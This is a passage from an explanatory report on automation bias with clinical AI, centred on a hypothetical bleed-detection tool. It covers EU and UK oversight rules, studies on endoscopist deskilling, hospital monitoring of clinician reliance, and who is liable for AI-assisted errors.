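| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it | The radiologist knows that half of the flags are false | The radiologist knows that it misses one bleed in ten |
| Remain aware of automation bias | May inspect the mark more critically | May search unflagged scans more fully |
| Interpret the output correctly | Treats the flag as a suspicion | Doesn't read "no bleed flagged" as an all-clear |
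| Disregard or override the output | Dismisses the flag | Can do so only after finding the bleed |
| Intervene or stop the system | Useful if a faulty update produces many false flags | Useful if someone notices a run of missed bleeds |

The provider can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the bleed software could require radiologists to open every image before signing a report, or the manufacturer could tell hospitals to have a second radiologist read one unflagged scan in 20.

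The second option costs the manufacturer almost nothing but protects few patients. Of every 1,000 scans, 820 have no flag, and 10 of those show a bleed. A second reader who sees 41 of the 820 will come across a missed bleed about once in every 2,000 scans. The sampling could still help a hospital estimate the miss rate over time. Because the device regulation favours safe design, a notified body has grounds to ask why the manufacturer built no safeguard into the device.

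### What the hospital must do

Article 26 requires deployers such as hospitals to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and alert the provider to risks. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Training alone would not meet this duty. A resident may know that a mark is probably false but feel unable to overrule it. Some radiologists in the aneurysm study described this kind of pressure. A hospital could reduce it by stating that radiologists may dismiss a mark without a second opinion, and by supporting those who do.

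Support should also include time. If a hospital reads 100 head scans a day and 82 have no flag, spending one more minute on each unflagged scan takes 82 minutes. A hospital that bought the software to save reading time, and cut its radiologists' hours to match, could train all of them and still leave them no time to search those scans. The Act sets no minimum for staffing or hours of training, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

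A notified body examines the product before sale but does not check staffing at every hospital that buys it. National authorities enforce the hospital's duties as deployer and are most likely to look closely after something has gone wrong.

### Whether awareness requires a change in behaviour

The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Read literally, the duty is only to make this awareness possible, so a provider could comply even if radiologists accepted as many wrong outputs as before.

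Awareness of automation bias is also a weak control by itself, because knowing about a general tendency does not reveal particular errors. A radiologist may understand the bias well and still not know which of 820 unflagged scans contain the 10 missed bleeds. In the earlier checking formula, awareness can correct an inflated belief about how often the software is right, but it does not make a check quicker or more likely to find a faint bleed. Even after 20 hours of training, physicians still followed planted errors.

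One reply is that awareness is only one of five required abilities, and that overseers must also be able to interpret, override and stop the system. Being able to override or stop it matters a great deal when software acts without waiting for approval, as an automatic insulin pump does. It adds less when software only advises, since every radiologist in the experiments was already free to ignore the advice. For such software, the requirement that overseers be able to interpret output correctly is more useful, because it gives the manufacturer a reason to change a misleading display such as "no bleed flagged".

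The better reply rests on the opening paragraphs of Article 14, which require a design that people can oversee effectively and oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health. It is hard to call oversight effective if the overseers miss most of the errors they could have caught. On this reading, awareness is one means of achieving effective oversight, and the provider needs evidence that the whole arrangement works. No court can settle which reading is right until the article applies.

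### How an assessor could verify it

An assessor could ask the manufacturer of the bleed software for any of four kinds of evidence, each more demanding than the one before:

1. **Documents:** The instructions describe automation bias and give the software's miss rate.
2. **Understanding:** After reading them, radiologists can explain the bias and what an unflagged scan means.
3. **Lasting awareness:** After three months of use, radiologists still give a realistic estimate of the miss rate. If their average estimate has fallen from 10% to 2%, their awareness has faded.
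4. **Behaviour:** Radiologists read scans that include visible bleeds the software missed, and they find nearly as many as radiologists working without it.

The word "remain" supports asking for the third kind, because a single training session shows only that people were aware that day. The word "effectively" supports asking for the fourth.

Article 14 does not specify what evidence is enough to show compliance. The European Commission has asked the European standards organisations for a technical standard on human oversight. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the article. If the standard calls only for information and training, most manufacturers will have little reason to test how users behave.

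### How the two laws fit together

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of experts from national authorities, and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance on the two laws in June 2025. *MDCG 2025-6* (MDCG, 2025) uses the term "medical device artificial intelligence" for products that can fall under both.

An AI device is generally high-risk under the AI Act if it needs a notified body under the device rules. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explainer on the guidance, adds that this status does not change the product's device class. The bleed software would therefore be a high-risk AI system as well as a device of class IIa or higher. A device in the lowest class that needs no notified body would not be subject to Article 14, even if its users over-relied on it.

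GMP Publishing's *EU Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also distinguishes "users" from "deployers". A user in the device regulation is the clinician or patient who handles the device, while a deployer in the AI Act is usually the hospital. For example, a manufacturer has to design for radiologists who are tired on night shifts, and the hospital has to decide the staffing and length of those shifts.

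According to OpenRegulatory, manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical documentation and conformity assessment, provided that they fully cover the requirements of both the AI Act and device law. For over-reliance, a manufacturer could add a column to its use-related risk analysis showing which Article 14 ability each control supports. A validation session with missed bleeds could provide evidence for both laws.

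The same flexibility could let a manufacturer use one weak usability test as evidence of both usability and human oversight. If the test included only correct AI output, the notified body would need to notice that participants had no errors to override.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, in agreement with the Council, and both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

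Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates for the high-risk rules:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education.
- **2 August 2028** for AI embedded in products that other EU laws already regulate, which include medical devices.

Guides written before the amendment, such as GMP Publishing's, list August 2027 as the start date for medical devices. The delay covers the provider's duties in Article 14 and the hospital's duties in Article 26, so neither set applies to medical devices yet.

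Under the Act's transitional provisions, high-risk systems already on the market generally come under it only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use two similar detection products in 2029, with Article 14 applying to only one of them.

The amendments also moved machinery into a different part of the Act, where the Act's requirements apply to products mainly through the sector's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators wanted to avoid overlapping rules. They did not move medical devices, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed doing so in a separate reform of the device regulations. If legislators agreed, Article 14 would no longer apply directly to AI medical devices, and its effect would depend on what the Commission carried over into device law.

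### What the UK's National Commission recommended

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. Device law there is still based on older EU directives, which require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error from a device's ergonomic features and the environment where it is used. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules.

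The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. The UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports broad public support for AI in healthcare on certain conditions, including "meaningful human oversight". According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, healthcare professionals who responded to a call for evidence warned that a lack of AI training could increase automation bias.

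The MHRA's final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), appeared on 10 September. Its most direct recommendation on human factors is for the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on building them into the development, design and testing of software and AI devices. HSSIB, which investigates patient-safety problems in England, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). It has also begun investigating AI scribes in hospitals. The MHRA already has general human factors guidance, so the new document will add most if it explains how to test users' responses to wrong AI output.

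The Commission proposed separate duties for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out the risk controls each side promises. For the bleed software, the manufacturer might promise to report the miss rate for each type of scanner and announce any update that changes it, and the hospital might promise to give radiologists enough time for unflagged scans. Health departments would also develop a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a particular AI product.

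Such contracts could make clear who must provide the conditions for oversight, a responsibility Article 26 leaves largely to the hospital. They would work less well when a small clinic has to accept a large supplier's standard terms.

The Commission also recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, agreed with the Commission's view that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes the related point that a person overseeing an AI system can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. A radiologist with 20 seconds for each unflagged scan would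 be close to that position.

HTN reports the Commission's concern that, under current British rules, many manufacturers declare their own AI products to be class I, the lowest-risk class, so people outside the company know little about the products' risks and benefits. No independent body would normally check the human factors work on a class I product. The Commission wants a better classification system and more oversight for some of these devices.

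The other gap concerns generated text. HTN also describes recent MHRA guidance on AI scribes, under which products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review" are not medical devices. This exclusion relies on clinicians catching errors, but physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed most of the erroneous drafts. The MHRA advises users to consider what information and practices they need to use these products safely, which leaves that task to hospitals and clinicians.

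The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), and set out first steps for each. MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells professionals that the changes could bring better evidence about AI tools, clearer responsibilities and stronger training. Acceptance alone places no new duty on manufacturers or hospitals, and any new duties will depend on the guidance, contracts and legislation that follow.

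### Performance of the human-AI team

In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten guiding principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. In the seventh, which covers products with a "human in the loop", the regulators ask developers to address human factors and whether people can interpret the output, and to focus on how well the human and the AI perform together rather than on the model alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the EU, published its own version of the principles in 2025.

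The manufacturer of the bleed software could truthfully report 90% sensitivity whether the software helps or harms patients overall. Alone, the software finds 90 of 100 bleeds. If radiologists using it dismiss 9 of its correct flags and overlook 4 of the 10 bleeds it misses, they find 87. That is four more than they would find without the software if their unaided total were 83, but two fewer if it were 89.

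Measures of team performance also cover both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI, whereas Article 14 mentions only over-reliance. A manufacturer that measured how radiologists and the AI perform together would notice if a warning made the radiologists dismiss too many correct flags. But the principles are voluntary, and they specify neither a study design nor a minimum result.

| Rules | What they require on reliance | From whom | With what evidence |
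|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Annex I | Reduce risks from use error without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | Manufacturer | Risk and usability documents, which a notified body examines for most clinical AI |
| AI Act, Article 14 (devices: August 2028) | Enable people to understand, interpret, override and stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Part of the device assessment; no specified user test |
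| AI Act, Article 26 (devices: August 2028) | Assign competent, trained and supported people with authority to oversee it | Hospital | The hospital's own records; no approval in advance |
| British device law | Reduce the risk of use error from ergonomic features and the environment | Manufacturer | Technical documents; often no outside check in class I |
| UK National Commission (accepted, not yet binding) | Build in human factors and agree who controls which risks | MHRA, manufacturers and healthcare providers | Depends on future guidance and contracts |
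| International principles (voluntary) | Concentrate on the performance of the human-AI team | Manufacturer | No specified test or threshold |
| FDA human factors guidance | Control use errors, especially on critical tasks | Manufacturer | A validation report for Category 3 applications |

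## What happens after release: skill loss, monitoring and liability

Clinicians can come to rely more on software over months of use, partly because the errors they miss do not affect their impression of how well it performs.

Suppose a radiologist using the hypothetical bleed software reads 2,000 scans in a year, including 200 with bleeds, and the software misses 20 of the bleeds. If the radiologist finds 12 of those 20, the software appears to have missed 12 of 192 known bleeds, or about 6%. If the radiologist starts to skim unflagged scans and finds only six, the software appears to have missed about 3%. Its true miss rate is 10% in both cases, but it looks better when the radiologist checks less, which seems to justify checking even less.

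Searching unflagged scans is also how radiologists practise finding bleeds unaided. With less practice, they may become less likely to catch an error even when they do check (*d* in the checking formula). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research on pilots by Casner and colleagues, in which automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Reading a scan is more like these mental tasks than like handling the controls.

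### Colonoscopies before and after routine AI

The best-known medical evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

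The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the software arrived (795) | After it arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
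| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall was still significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. None of the other changes was significant.

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Counting procedures both with and without AI, they performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

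The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period add to this doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. A change in patients could explain why both later rates were lower, but so could a loss of skill larger than the software's benefit.

The five women among the 19 endoscopists also account for about two-thirds of the fall in detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Part of the women's fall could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

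*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also repeats a published objection that if skill had been lost, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas should have declined significantly, but did not. The first part of this objection is weak, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the count varies so much between patients that a fall of this size is hard to confirm. The steady rate of advanced adenomas suggests that any loss mainly affected smaller growths, but there were so few advanced adenomas that a fall of almost half would also fit the data.

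Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that regular users of AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to work without it. If so, their performance could recover much faster than if they had lost skill.

### Later evidence on skill loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

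| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was significant. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before having it.

The inexperienced group's result is weak evidence against skill loss. These doctors were still learning, and the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. The experienced group's result is stronger evidence, because its confidence interval makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. But AI had not improved this group's detection, so these doctors may never have come to depend on it. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where the Polish results suggest a loss was most likely.

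Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on them might have faded once the software was gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, makes this explanation less convincing. One hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the software arrived got even better without it. However, the study did not randomise patients, and three years is long enough for learning to offset a loss of skill.

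AI may even help beginners to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, but they studied only six endoscopists. When Sánchez reviewed the literature in October 2026, the Polish study was the only one with direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI. Skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven, and results after three months of exposure are weak evidence of the effects after ten years.

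Evidence from outside medicine suggests that longer exposure can matter. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when their firm no longer had it. The article also reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Learning less in the first place, rather than losing an existing skill, may be the greater danger for a trainee radiologist who has never worked without AI marks.

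Clinicians can also lose confidence. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who used AI to plan radiotherapy said they had become slower without it. One physicist reported doubting their own judgment even when they disagreed with the AI. A clinician with such doubts may accept a wrong plan despite having the skill to spot the error. An oncologist in the same study made at least one plan a week without AI to stay in practice. These are personal accounts from one setting, and nobody has shown that one plan a week is enough.

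Health-system leaders disagree about how much it would matter if clinicians lost skills. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills clinicians need to retain for when AI is unavailable. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalls similar fears that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen in an emergency. He says the technology improved over time until surgeons could handle many complications without open surgery.

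That comparison supports letting a skill fade once the technology can deal with its own failures. Detection software cannot do this yet. Patients depend on the radiologist's unaided skill to catch the 10 bleeds per 1,000 scans that the hypothetical software misses.

### Why incident reports rarely show over-reliance

Few people would report an overlooked bleed as a device problem if it looks like an ordinary misreading. The patient's record shows what the radiologist decided, but not whether the software's failure to flag the bleed influenced that decision. It may not even show what the worklist displayed that night.

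Better records would only partly help. Suppose the software misses 10 bleeds and radiologists overlook four of them, two of which they would have overlooked without the software. The software contributed to the other two errors, but no investigator can tell which two those are, and the radiologists may not know either. Commission errors are even less likely to appear, because an unnecessary follow-up scan looks like caution.

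Reports in the FDA's public database of device incidents provide little information about AI. For a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI, and 148 had too little information to tell. These reports cover only incidents that someone linked to a device, so they would miss cases of over-reliance that look like ordinary misreadings.

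### What a hospital could log

A hospital can learn more by monitoring ordinary use. The simplest measure is the share of outputs that clinicians accept, but a rise in acceptance can be good or bad. In this invented example, software produces 1,000 outputs a month.

| | First month | A year later: better model | A year later: less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 855 of 900 | 912 of 960 | 855 of 900 |
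| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 of 100 | 16 of 40 | 73 of 100 |
| **Overall acceptance** | **89.5%** | **92.8%** | **92.8%** |

Acceptance rises by the same amount either way, but accepted errors fall from 40 to 16 if the model has improved and rise to 73 if clinicians are checking less. To find out which has happened, the hospital could have experts review 200 accepted outputs chosen at random. They would expect about three errors with an improved model and about 16 with less checking. The experts should judge each case before seeing the model's output, or they may accept the same errors.

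Four kinds of data would make this monitoring more useful:

- **Acceptance by type of case.** The hospital should separate flagged scans from unflagged ones, and record the scanner and the software version. A fall in accuracy on one scanner can disappear in an average.
- **Time spent.** A general fall in reading time is ambiguous, as it was in the aneurysm study. A sharp fall on unflagged scans alone is more worrying, especially if some reports carry a signature a few seconds after the scan opened.
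- **Edits to drafts.** Editing rates are most useful alongside an audit of the drafts. If the audit finds serious errors in 5% of drafts, but clinicians correct such errors in only 2%, then about three notes in every 100 enter the record with a serious error.
- **Periodic cases without AI.** These show whether unaided skill is declining. A second set, read with AI and containing errors the software really made, would show whether clinicians still catch them.

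The UK's breast screening programme already tests the people who read its mammograms. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* describes PERFORMS, a scheme that every reader must take part in. Each test has 60 cases, and readers receive individual feedback that compares them with their colleagues.

A 60-case test is too small to measure one person's skill precisely. If 20 of the cases were cancers and a reader found 14, the reader's true detection rate could be from about 50% to 90%. Combining the results of ten readers with the same score would narrow the range for their average rate to roughly 64% to 76%, so a department could notice a general decline long before it could identify which reader was declining. Readers also know they are being tested, so if the Polish doctors were making less effort rather than losing skill, they might still have done well on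 such a test.

The software needs regular tests too. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to good AI may miss a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. The editorial recommends routine local audits. An audit on the day of an update would catch the change before readers discovered it through their own mistakes.

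On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. The topics included performance measures, data sources, triggers for reassessing a device, and human-AI interaction, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that the request did not set out new guidance or expectations, but its 2026 discussion paper again raised the idea of relying more on monitoring after release.

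Crowell & Moring, a law firm, suggests how an imaging company might respond to the request. The company could track sensitivity, specificity and false positives through hospital records, combine automatic alerts for changes in the data with periodic review by radiologists, and use clinicians' feedback to update the model. Like the monitoring Innolitics describes, these steps mainly monitor the software, so the company would also need the hospital's logs to measure how much clinicians rely on it.

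Hospitals and clinicians may hesitate to keep logs of how clinicians use AI, because a record that a radiologist spent four seconds on a scan the AI didn't flag could help a patient's lawyer as well as a safety team.

### How liability pushes doctors towards the AI

Two radiologists in the aneurysm study worried about the legal consequences of ignoring a mark. Research with mock juries suggests their worry was justified. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study published in the journal *NEJM AI* and led by Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with sham AI results. Participants judged simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, with disastrous results for the patient.

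Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case.

These results give doctors a reason to over-rely on AI whether or not it flags a scan. A radiologist who dismisses a flag risks being sued if the flag was correct, while one who follows a false flag usually causes only an extra scan. With the hypothetical bleed software, a radiologist who ordered further tests after every flag would order them for 90 healthy people in every 1,000 scans. Bernstein is concerned about this sort of defensive medicine. On unflagged scans, where patients most need the radiologist to search for bleeds, the legal incentive to do so is weakest, because a radiologist who misses a bleed has less to fear if the software missed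 it too.

Jurors can reasonably count a correct AI flag against a doctor, since it is some evidence that the abnormality was visible. But they don't see the false flags that the doctor correctly dismissed. In simulated cases, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate, which gave them some of that context. These cases can't show how large the effect would be in a real court, and there are few precedents.

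In later work, Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. This would give doctors a legal incentive to do the checks that protect patients, provided they have time for them.

### Who should answer for errors

In 2025, Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently see doctors as more liable for AI-assisted medical decisions than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators. They argued that too much responsibility shifts to doctors because they appear to control the technology.

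Contracts can shift liability further towards doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the US are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

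In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state legislation to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a product that then causes harm, the AMA wants the organisations that imposed the requirement to be held responsible. It would also require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

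*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an AMA issue brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of its development and use is outside their control. In one of its examples, the AI makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to verify it.

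*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Hospitals generally also want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, arguing that flaws are hard to identify in opaque systems. These are good reasons to hold developers responsible for software errors, but they are weaker for over-reliance, which depends partly on staffing and workload that only the hospital controls.

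AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring requirements proportional to risk would be compatible with that position, but reliance can be a serious risk even when a product's software performs exactly as its maker promised.

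Many cases could depend on how the AMA's phrase "as intended" is interpreted. If the instructions for the bleed software require radiologists to search every unflagged scan fully, a radiologist who skims one has not used it as intended and might lose the shield. A manufacturer could then protect itself with a sentence in the manual, much as the Alabama developer did with its licence, even if it knew few radiologists had time to comply. The shield would work better if "intended" use meant what trained clinicians do under normal conditions, which manufacturers could establish through realistic validation tests and hospital logs.

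Placing more liability on developers would have side effects. A company that is liable for missed bleeds has a reason to improve its software, but it can also reduce misses by lowering the threshold for a flag. Radiologists would then face more false flags, and would have to follow up more of them if they could still lose a lawsuit for dismissing a true one.
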